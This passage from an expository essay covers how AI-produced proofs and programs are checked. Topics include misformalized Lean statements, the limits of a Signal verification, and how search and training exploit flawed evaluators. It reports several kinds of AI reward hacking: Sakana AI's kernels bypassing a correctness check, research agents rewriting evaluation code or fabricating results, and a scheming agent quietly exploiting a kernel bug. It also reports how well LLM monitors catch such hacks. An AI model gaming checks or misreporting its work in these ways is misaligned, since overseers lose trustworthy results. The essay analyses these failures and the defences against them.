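The second difference is more serious. It is in a bound on a pressure term, which the manuscript uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The manuscript's bound depends only on one measure of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and its derivation uses a different method. The manuscript's bound doesn't follow from the Lean one, so a referee checking the manuscript has to verify this step by hand.

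OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply. It says its repository contains formalizations of the "results presented in" the manuscript, which could mean the main theorems or every numbered estimate. Bastounis and colleagues have shown that the claim is false if it covers every numbered estimate, but they do not dispute it for the main theorems. Scientific American's report that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness was fair as a description of the theorem, but it overstated the correctness of the manuscript.

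Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so none can translate every possible text faithfully. A particular ambiguity may still be easy to resolve, and Green resolved the one in problem 57 with a short message.

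Sometimes the formal theorem is not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw the words "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

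### Connes's rigidity conjecture

For many of these results, the AI that wrote the proof also wrote the formal statement. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced results in August 2026, says that the model formalized each argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the repository listed no uses of `sorry` in any of the ten. The absence of `sorry` rules out unproved steps, but a complete proof can still be about a wrongly defined object.

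One of the ten results disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about groups. A group is a set with a reversible way of combining its members, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build a larger object, called a von Neumann algebra, from a group, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. According to MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Connes proposed that this never happens within a certain class of infinite groups, all of which satisfy a strong condition called property (T). OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many different groups in that class that all have the same algebra.

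Anyone relying on the formal version has to check that its definitions of property (T) and of the algebra are the usual ones. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) provides some reassurance, because it gives another counterexample, found at about the same time and independently of OpenAI's project. This counterexample is a pair of different groups with the same algebra, and one such pair is enough to disprove the conjecture.

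*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) concludes that the conjecture would still be false if someone found a flaw in OpenAI's argument. It also notes that Zhou's pair does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite list. Lean has not fully checked Zhou's result, as far as the archive *Lean Pool* (2026) records. The archive lists only a conditional formalization, whose proof assumes some other results.

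### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is much better safeguarded. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no paper. Because there was no ordinary proof to compare with the code, accepting the result depended entirely on the formal statement and the Lean check.

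The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib's formal version states that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, except the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value, because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere and Mathlib's definition assigns one there.

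This statement was public long before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have shaped it to fit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it together with a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes, which belongs to the same theory. The proof of Dirichlet's theorem is also some evidence that the surrounding definitions are right, because a serious error in them would probably have obstructed it.

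The Lean and Mathlib communities reported their examination a day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Community members put that statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. They then used two independent tools, one of them Comparator, to compare it with the theorem proved in Alpöge's library. Both tools showed that the statements were exactly the same.

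Dozens of people also compiled the library, and several checkers, including Lean's official kernel, accepted the exported proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The communities then declared full confidence in the result. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) mentions that the library also proves a generalisation, but that the endorsement covers only the classical hypothesis. The generalisation has its own formal statement, which people need to examine separately.

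### What the Signal proof leaves outside

A formal statement of what software should do is usually harder to get right than a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A natural specification for a program that sorts a list is that the output must be in increasing order, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. If the program must be fast, or must not leave copies of the list in memory, the specification has to include those requirements too.

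In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind had applied this kind of proof to Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Agents in a system called AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the service's core cryptographic protections. The proof goes down to machine instructions, the elementary commands that a processor carries out. A proof about the original code would have to assume that the compiler, the program that translates the code into instructions, made no mistakes, but this proof does not.

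The proof covers less than its title suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covers a harness, a small program for using part of Signal's code, with one-to-one sessions and messages. It does not cover all of libsignal, the library that the code comes from. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long, according to EconoTimes, but its length does not affect how much of Signal it covers.

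Any proof of this type also needs a formal description of what each machine instruction does. A real processor may differ from that description or leak information in ways it omits, such as through how long a calculation takes. Cryptographic proofs normally also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. They also specify what the attacker can do, so a proof that someone who intercepts a message learns nothing about its contents doesn't protect a user whose unlocked phone has been stolen.

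The proof is still valid, but a user who asks "is Signal secure?" is asking about a phone, an app, a network and other people, while the formal statement covers a program and a mathematical model of the program's surroundings. Engineers have to judge how well the model fits the real surroundings, and may have to judge again whenever those surroundings change.

### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to test a definition on cases where people know the answer. When Gemini translated conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to first prove *test lemmas*, which confirmed that the formal definition of each sequence gave the right first few terms. A test lemma for problem 125 could require a proof that 61 is in A + B and 62 is not. This would catch a mistake about the bases or the digits, but not the wrong kind of density, since no finite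 number of terms determines a density.

Whoever writes an evaluator can do the same by testing it on candidates whose correct scores are known. The faulty cap set evaluator would fail this test at once, because it gives a score of 6 in two dimensions, where the maximum is 4. A known optimum also exposed the error in Georgiev and colleagues' triangle problem.

Trying to prove the negation of a statement can reveal a missing condition. An agent that tried to disprove the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem would almost immediately find a counterexample using zeros. This method can't detect a statement that is true but too weak. A related test is to look for a contradiction among a theorem's assumptions, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous problem is also a good reason to reread the formal statement.

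Two people can translate a question separately and then use a proof assistant to try to prove that their versions are equivalent. This test is exact and will probably expose a mistake made by only one translator, but it can't expose a mistake that both make. If both translators had taken "density" in problem 125 to mean natural density, their versions would have agreed and been wrong. The check is also weaker when the translators are copies of one model, since they may make the same mistakes.

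Of these methods, only expert reading directly compares the statement with what the asker meant. The ideal reader is the person who asked the question, as Green was for problem 57. Erdős died in 1996, so experts have to work out what he meant from his papers and from what would make a question interesting.

Authors can make it easier for readers to compare formal statements with written ones. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), a paper in algebra, includes a table that matches its results to the Lean theorems that prove them. The paper notes that one formal definition requires a degree (number of connections) of at least 7, where the written definition requires 5, and explains that every random network in the paper has a larger degree. It also lists what Lean has not checked, including the part of its first main theorem about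 probability, so readers don't have to discover these gaps in the code themselves.

A shared library divides the work of reading formal statements among many people. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. When many theorems use the same definition, an error in it is likely to make one of them impossible to prove or obviously too easy. Experts also review what is added. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but are deeply concerned about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. If AI wrote a library the size of Mathlib faster than people could read it, the library would lack the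 main reason for trusting Mathlib, which is that many people have checked it.

### How much a person has to read

Reading a formal statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem takes only about two lines to state, and most mathematicians could learn to read those in an afternoon.

A reader has to check the definitions used in a theorem's statement but can ignore those used only in its proof. Suppose the statement uses a definition D, and the proof uses a lemma about another definition, E. If D is wrong, the theorem has the wrong meaning. An error in E doesn't affect the theorem, because the lemma is still a true result about whatever E actually defines, and the kernel has confirmed that the theorem follows from it.

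Yanahama and Sannai wrote a program that applies this rule. It starts from a theorem and lists the definitions used in its statement, then everything those definitions use. It ignores links that come only from the proof of a theorem. If everything on the list and in Mathlib has the right meaning, so does the theorem. They counted the items that remained in six Lean projects.

| Result | Items it depends on | Items left to read |
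|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem, about sums of waves | 1,963 | 5 |
| A theorem on Brownian motion, a kind of random movement | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem, from quantum physics | 196 | 94 |
| A security result for XMSS, a method for digital signatures | 9 | 8 |

The average reduction was between 94% and 99% in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but only 27% in the XMSS project. That project's definitions describe cryptographic procedures, and every step of a procedure can affect what a theorem about it means. Signal's protections are also procedures, so reviewing a specification like Signal's will probably require more reading than reviewing the Riemann hypothesis. The counts are only a rough guide to how much work a review takes, because the time needed to read a definition may range from a minute to a week.

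Some mathematical statements also need long definitions, so there can be a lot to check even without a proof. In November 2026 Xena described a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups is an even more awkward case. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem states that each of them is on a certain list, which includes 26 exceptional groups called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The formal statement of the theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

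According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is some evidence, because if a mistake in a definition had left a real sporadic group off the list, the theorem would be false and there should be no proof. But a mistake that let extra groups onto the list would leave the theorem true and make it easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

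## How search exploits errors in a checker

A checker with the right specification can still contain a mistake. The mistake may rarely matter when people check a few results a year, but it can matter a great deal in a search that scores many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones. FunSearch's evaluator, for example, scored millions of programs.

### A one-in-a-million error

Suppose a checker wrongly passes each bad candidate with probability e, independently of the others. One bad candidate fails with probability 1 − e, and N of them all fail with probability (1 − e)^N. The probability that at least one passes is therefore

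1 − (1 − e)^N.

If e is one in a million, someone who checks ten bad candidates has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of accepting one. For a search that tries a million bad candidates, the chance is

1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 63%,

and for four million it is 98%. To bring the chance down to 1% for a million candidates, the error rate would have to be about one in 100 million.

The chance that a candidate that passes is correct also depends on how rare correct answers are. Suppose a checker passes every correct candidate and one in a million wrong ones. If only one candidate in ten million is correct, the checker will pass about one correct answer and ten wrong ones among ten million candidates, so a candidate that passes has only a 9% chance of being right. If half the candidates were correct, only about one pass in a million would be wrong. Open problems are closer to the first case, because correct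 answers to them are hard to find.

A second checker helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If each checker passes one bad candidate in a million, both will pass only one in a trillion. Running the first checker again usually doesn't help, because it will make the same mistake.

### The best of many noisy scores

Measured scores have random errors as well. Suppose a search produces 150 equally good candidates, and each score is the true quality plus an independent error that follows a bell curve. The chance that all 150 errors are below t standard deviations is

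Φ(t)^150,

where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve below t. At t = 2.6, Φ(t) is about 0.9953 and the result is about one half, so the largest error is as likely as not to exceed 2.6 standard deviations. Its average is also about 2.6. The top candidate is no better than the rest, but on average it looks 2.6 standard deviations better than it is.

For example, imagine 150 models that would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. If each model is tested on its own random sample of 400 questions, the standard deviation of its score is 2.3 percentage points. The best score will be about 76%, which overstates that model's ability by six points. With a million models, the expected error would be nearly five standard deviations, or about 11 points.

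A held-out test corrects this exaggeration. The winner's expected score on 400 fresh questions is 70% again. But if people use the same held-out questions to choose among many winners, those questions become part of the search and the exaggeration returns. A held-out test also does little about a consistent mistake in the scoring program, which may affect the fresh questions in the same way.

### When the search learns from the score

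Both calculations assume that the candidates are independent. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which can make a mistake in the checker much easier to exploit. Suppose exploiting it requires three particular changes to a program, and a model makes each one once in 100 tries. A blind search would make all three together about once in a million tries. If each change raises the score a little, a search that keeps improvements needs about 100 tries per change, or 300 in total. AlphaEvolve could improve gradually in this way when it exploited the straight lines in Georgiev and colleagues' triangle problem.

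Developers can also train a model on a checker's verdicts, as Hubert and colleagues did with AlphaProof. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses what happens when such a checker makes mistakes. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The paper divides accepted answers into correct ones, with probability p_G, and hacks, with probability p_H. The expected reward depends only on the total,

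p = p_G + p_H,

so training can raise it by increasing either part.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct at first and 2% are hacks, so the checker accepts 32%. After training, 25% are correct and 45% are hacks, so it accepts 70%. The developer sees the acceptance rate more than double, while the model gives fewer correct answers. The paper derives the conditions under which this happens and notes that they can hold at one stage of training and not at another. An audit early in training may therefore miss a problem that develops later.

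### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that searched for faster kernels, the small programs that each run one calculation on a chip. Language models took calculations written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and rewrote them as kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. The system kept the fastest kernels that passed a correctness test and used them as examples for the next round, much as AlphaEvolve does.

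Sakana AI claimed that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave smaller typical speedups on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. The median across all 250 was 1.34 times, but Lange and colleagues' project page also listed speedups of up to 381 times.

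Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the claimed speedups. Within days Sakana AI admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation and promised to revise the paper.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write CUDA kernels, describes a fault in KernelBench's evaluation code. The evaluator ran the PyTorch version first, and the new kernel then reused the memory that held the PyTorch version's answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already there. Doing less work would also make it faster, so a search for speed would favour kernels that exploited the fault.

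Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the fuller correction in September, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

Many of these flaws were in the tasks. In some tasks, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could be as large as the answer. If every correct output is below 0.00001 and the evaluator allows errors of that size, a kernel that always returns zero will pass. Other tasks gave nearly the same output regardless of the input, and each task used only one configuration of inputs. The new benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures running time in several ways.

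Exploits have continued despite better evaluators. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark for kernels, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for exploits. The most common exploit was calculating at lower precision than the task required. Others interfered with the timing or replayed stored answers. The true share may be higher, since the benchmark's checks may have missed some.

### Research agents that could change their verifier

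Sakana AI's search came across kernels that exploited the evaluator by chance. An agent with file access can read the evaluator's code and even rewrite it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Autoresearch*, using 13 long machine learning tasks, such as training a language model on a fixed budget. One task was based on the weak-to-strong problem that Wen and colleagues had given to their alignment agents. The agents in the study ran on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 and worked through a command line, and an automatic verifier scored their results.

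Li and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the agent gets its reward by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. In some runs, the agent changed the evaluation code or fabricated result files. In others, it trained on test data or reported only the best results. For example, reporting the best of several random starts when the task requires their average is cheating by means of the selection effect calculated above.

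Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether another language model could spot the hacks. They collected 41 runs with natural hacks, confirmed by people, and made another 128 by inserting hacking commands into transcripts of other runs and adjusting the later output to match. The median transcript was more than a million characters long and had 264 commands, one of which was a hack.

| Monitor | Share of flagged commands that were hacks | Share of hacks found | Combined score (F1) |
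|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3 |

These figures are averages over transcripts, and the table omits four models that scored between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2. Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the hacks. Every transcript contained at least one hack, so the test doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag a transcript that had none.

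The study doesn't report an overall rate of hacking, and 41 is only the number of natural cases in the benchmark. In preliminary experiments, the agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The scoring also limits what the natural cases can show about incentives. In the weak-to-strong task, for instance, the verifier always returned zero, so no hack could have raised the actual reward.

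Earlier measurements suggest that even a low rate of hacking matters in a large search. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. If runs are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one in 100 contains a hack. If one does, a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring run will probably select it, because a successful hack can give a perfect score.

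Forbidding hacks is easy and seems to work well, but it requires trusting the agent to obey, which automatic checking was supposed to make unnecessary. Separating the agent from its evaluator doesn't require this trust. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, rebuilds each submission from its source code and runs it under an account that can't read the expected answers or change the score. It stops all the agent's processes before calculating the reward. Its developers also attacked their own evaluators to look for flaws.

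An agent can exploit even an evaluator it can't see or edit. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. Three frontier models were told to look for hacks but had no access to the evaluators' code, and they found hacks in 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks. Because the models were told to look for hacks, these figures don't show how often agents exploit evaluators unprompted. Many tasks had several flaws, so fixing one could leave others open.

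A language model can also review each submission before anyone accepts it. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), agents could edit the test files for short programming problems. A model was very good at detecting clear cases of hacking, and held-out tests added little. Li and colleagues' transcripts were much longer, which probably explains some of the difference. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that separate reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they knew the submission had passed the original evaluator. A reviewer is therefore more useful as a second checker if it doesn't see the first checker's verdict.

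Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve users to fix the random seeds in their evaluators and to test winning programs on held-out data. Fixed seeds prevent a program from getting a better score by running again. The search can still find programs that suit those seeds, so the held-out test is also necessary.

### Errors in proof checkers

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can also accept a proof that doesn't establish what people think it establishes. The simplest way to cause this is to add an axiom. If an author adds the axiom that 0 = 1, every statement follows, including false ones. The kernel correctly accepts such a proof, because the steps from the axiom to the conclusion are valid. Listing the axioms the theorem depends on reveals the problem immediately.

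Compiled code is a less obvious risk. Some proofs involve calculations that would take the kernel a very long time. Lean's `native_decide` tactic compiles the calculation, runs it and accepts the answer without repeating the work in the kernel. The proof then depends on the compiler, which is much larger than the kernel and so has more places for a mistake. Lean records this dependence as an extra axiom, so a reviewer who allows only the three standard axioms will reject the proof.

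An error in the kernel is more serious because the list of axioms would look normal. Lean's developers have fixed errors that let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Features that make the kernel faster can add to the risk. For example, the kernel passes arithmetic on large whole numbers to a separate library, and a wrong answer from that library could lead it to accept a false theorem.

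A single error of this kind can be enough to prove anything. Careless use of the error would be easy to notice, because the system could prove both a statement and its negation. AlphaProof's training rewarded it for any proof that Lean accepted, but the system still failed on many Olympiad problems, so it probably had not found a general way to prove false statements. A scheming agent could avoid notice by using the error only once, in a proof that people expected to succeed.

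The best defence is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. A false proof that exploits a mistake in one kernel will fail in the other unless both have the same mistake. This protection isn't perfect, because programmers who work from the same description of Lean's logic may make similar mistakes. Some checkers also come with formal proofs of their own soundness, which makes such mistakes less likely. Comparator also protects against a changed statement, an extra axiom or interference with the file.

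I know of no measured rate of false acceptance for Lean to compare with the 22% of tasks in the audit of evaluators, but the risk is almost certainly much smaller. The same kernel checks every theorem, so thousands of users benefit when someone finds and fixes a mistake, whereas a new task usually needs a new evaluator. The kernel also gives no partial credit that could lead a search towards an error step by step. If someone finds an error, people can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. For a mathematician who uses these defences, a misformalized statement is a more likely problem than a false proof.

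### Whether finite evaluation always leaves room for gaming

All these defences deal with particular mistakes. Wang and Huang (2026, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*) argue that reward hacking would remain even if engineers fixed every bug, because an evaluation can cover only some of the qualities that people care about. They adapt an older result from economics that workers paid for measurable tasks neglect tasks that are not measured.

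In their model, a piece of work has N qualities and the evaluator measures K of them, with K smaller than N. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among the qualities, and more effort on a quality improves it by less and less. The user gives quality i an importance w_i, and the evaluator rewards it with weight r_i. The agent acts as if the importance of each quality were

- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluator measures it
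- (1 − λ)w_i if it does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluator's rewards, rather than the user's real aims, drive the agent. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above 0, the agent puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluator doesn't measure, and the user gets a worse result than the same effort could have produced.

Suppose a programmer wants code that is correct and readable, and values the two equally, but has an evaluator that measures only correctness. The programmer has 100 units of effort to spend, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and w and r both equal 1.

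| λ | Effort on correctness | Effort on readability | Total value to the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

The proof is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than the paper's language suggests. An agent that neglects readability has not necessarily cheated, and when λ is 0.5 the programmer loses only 5% of the possible value. The result also assumes that λ is above 0, meaning the agent's aims already differ from the user's.

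Wang and Huang then argue that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need evaluation. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to evaluate and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator that covers five qualities per tool would cover 50 of the 55 for 10 tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 for 100 tools.

Coverage may plausibly fall in this way, but that doesn't mean the harm rises. The proof assumes that lower coverage always means more distortion. The earlier result does not establish this, and in the model the opposite can happen. In the programmer's example with λ at 0.5, the evaluator covers one of two qualities and the loss is 5%. If it covers one of 100 equally important qualities, with the same weights, the loss is about 0.5%. Each of the other 99 loses a little effort to the measured one, but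 the remaining effort is still divided among them in the same proportions.

The paper also says that a single overall score can control only one dimension of quality. This is wrong for a checker that accepts a result only when every condition holds. For example, a Sudoku checker can give one verdict on all 27 rows, columns and boxes, and reject the grid if any of them contains an error.

Wang and Huang exempt evaluations that cover every quality, which they consider possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to make their work deliberately hard to evaluate. Lean leaves little opportunity for this, because its kernel checks obscure and clear proofs by the same rules. However, the exemption applies only to the claim in the formal statement. The equations for AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme cover everything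 that makes it correct, but not its rounding error, so a search that used only those equations could return an inaccurate scheme that still satisfies them.

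## The conditions under which a result can be accepted without trusting its producer

FunSearch found both the 512-point cap set and the Weibull rule for bin packing, using the same language model and the same kind of search. Mathematicians have since used the cap set to build larger ones, but the Weibull rule came last in all 12 collections of lists that Sim and colleagues tried. The model was no more trustworthy in one case than in the other, so the difference must come from the checks and from what people concluded from them.

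### Seven conditions

Comparing the cases suggests seven conditions for accepting a result without trusting its producer.

1. People fix the claim before the search starts, including exactly what would count as meeting it. Experts wrote the Olympiad problems in Lean before AlphaProof began work on them.
2. The verdict depends only on the candidate. It would be the same whoever made the candidate, and the candidate can't get a better one by working out what the test contains. A list of 512 points can't work out anything.
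3. False acceptance is rare even under heavy search. Among all the candidates that a search tries, the wrong ones that pass are far fewer, on average, than the correct ones that pass. Sakana AI's search for fast kernels broke this condition when it found a flaw in the correctness test.
4. Checking is cheap enough to repeat, and outsiders can do it. Anyone with a computer can test all 130,816 pairs of points in the cap set.
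5. The producer can't alter the checker or its verdict. Some of the research agents that Li and colleagues studied could, and they rewrote the evaluation code.
6. One accepted result has value alone, however many attempts failed. FunSearch's 136 unsuccessful runs took nothing away from the four that found 512 points.
7. People can find a wrong acceptance and reverse it. Google can keep measuring the effect of its scheduling rule and replace the rule if the savings disappear.

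The table applies the conditions to five cases. The bin-packing claim is that the new rules beat best fit on the lists users are likely to have. The scheduling claim is that the new rule saves capacity in Google's data centres. The last column covers the nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus solved.

| Condition | Cap set | Bin packing | Data-centre scheduling | Olympiad proofs | Erdős proofs |
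|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim fixed before the search | Yes | Only for the test lists | Yes | Yes | Yes, but two problems needed correcting |
| Verdict depends only on the candidate | Yes | No, also on the choice of lists | No, also on the workloads | Yes | Yes |
| False acceptance rare | Yes | No | Probably, after measurements in use | Yes | Yes for proofs, less so for statements |
| Cheap and open to outsiders | Yes | Yes | Only Google can repeat it | Yes | Yes |
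| Producer can't alter the checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value alone | Yes | Only for similar lists | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Wrong acceptance reversible | Yes | Yes | Yes, while Google keeps measuring | Yes | Yes |

The bin packing result meets the conditions poorly because the claim is broad. A narrower claim, that the rule uses fewer containers than best fit on 20 particular lists, would meet the first three conditions, but hardly anyone needs to pack those lists. The Olympiad proofs also have little value on their own, because the organisers already had solutions. People cared about them as evidence of AlphaProof's ability, and for that purpose the two problems it failed to solve matter as much as the three it solved.

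### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose that two packing rules are equally good, and that someone compares them on 12 collections of lists, with an even chance of either rule winning each one. The new rule wins at least one collection with probability

1 − (1/2)¹² ≈ 99.98%.

A producer that can decide afterwards which collection the claim was about can therefore nearly always report a win. Exact scores don't have this weakness, because a 512-point cap set is valid even if a mathematician found it while looking for something else. So people must fix the claim in advance if the score is measured, but if it is exact, they only need a precise claim that they read before relying on it. Fixing the claim early is still useful, because a producer that writes its own formal statement can choose one that merely resembles the theorem people wanted.

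The second condition, that the verdict depends only on the candidate, is harder to do without. A packing program that stored an excellent solution for each of the 20 test lists would get a very high score, even if it packed every other list badly. In principle, any candidate that takes an input could exploit the test in this way, but a finished proof or a set of points could not, because it takes no input. The condition also requires that the producer's identity make no difference, which is necessary almost by definition. When people grade proofs by hand, they have to take steps to ensure this. The referees in the First Proof project, for example, worked double-blind.

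The check must also rarely accept a wrong result. Adamczewski and Bloom compare their benchmark with two benchmarks of open problems whose checks can fall short of this. One of them, HorizonMath, accepts a proposed formula if it agrees with a known numerical value to many digits. A wrong formula could also agree, so HorizonMath's developers describe accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. They also need a language model to reject answers that just copy out the number.

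The checker does not also have to accept every correct result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about points in a plane. The written proof took 18 pages, but according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. Lean could not accept the result until someone did that work. This strictness takes time and excludes some correct results, but it doesn't let wrong ones through.

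The condition that the producer can't alter the checker applies only to the check that decides the verdict. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model full control of the computer on which it worked, so it could have rewritten its own copy of Lean or of the problem. This would not have affected the verdict, because the deciding check ran on a separate computer with clean copies of Lean and the problem statement, and received only the text of the proof. Without that separation, the producer might have written the "accepted" verdict itself.

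A check doesn't have to be fast, since one that takes a year is as conclusive as one that takes a second. Speed helps indirectly, because people can run several independent checkers and so accept fewer false results. If outsiders can't run the check, only insiders can accept the result without trusting its producer. Google's engineers can rely on the scheduling rule without trusting Gemini, but everyone else who believes the 0.7% figure is trusting Google.

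Whether checking a result is enough depends on what people want to conclude from it. Someone who tosses a coin 100 times and reports only the heads makes about 50 true statements, and a listener who checks each one will still get the wrong idea of the coin. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 contain 372 groups of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. A mathematician who wants to use one theorem from the release can ignore the thousands of failures, but anyone estimating the model's ability has to count them. A conclusion that draws on many results therefore requires trust in how the producer chose which ones to report, even if every result is correct.

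Being able to reverse a mistake reduces the harm from a wrong verdict, though it doesn't make the verdict more reliable. Less than 24 hours after posting the 722 papers, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A false theorem that stays up for a day is likely to do little harm, but a faulty circuit is much more expensive once a factory has made a million copies of it. A 1% chance of a mistake that costs $1,000 to undo costs $10 on average, while the same chance of a $100 million mistake costs $1 million. So people need a much lower rate of false acceptance where they can't undo a mistake.

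Four conditions therefore remain necessary in every case: the claim must be precise, the verdict must depend only on the candidate, false acceptances must be rare, and the producer must be unable to alter the checker. For a single claim, these conditions are also sufficient. If the people relying on a result understand the claim, and the checker is sound and intact, then a candidate that passes almost certainly has the claimed property, whether or not the producer is honest. The four conditions provide what the argument for applying the method to alignment needs from its second premise, but only for one claim at a time. Conclusions that combine many results must also account for the results nobody reported.

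### Success rates and FrontierMath Erdős

Announcements of AI successes in mathematics usually leave out the information needed to judge how capable the system is. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much people helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the published literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody can compare them.

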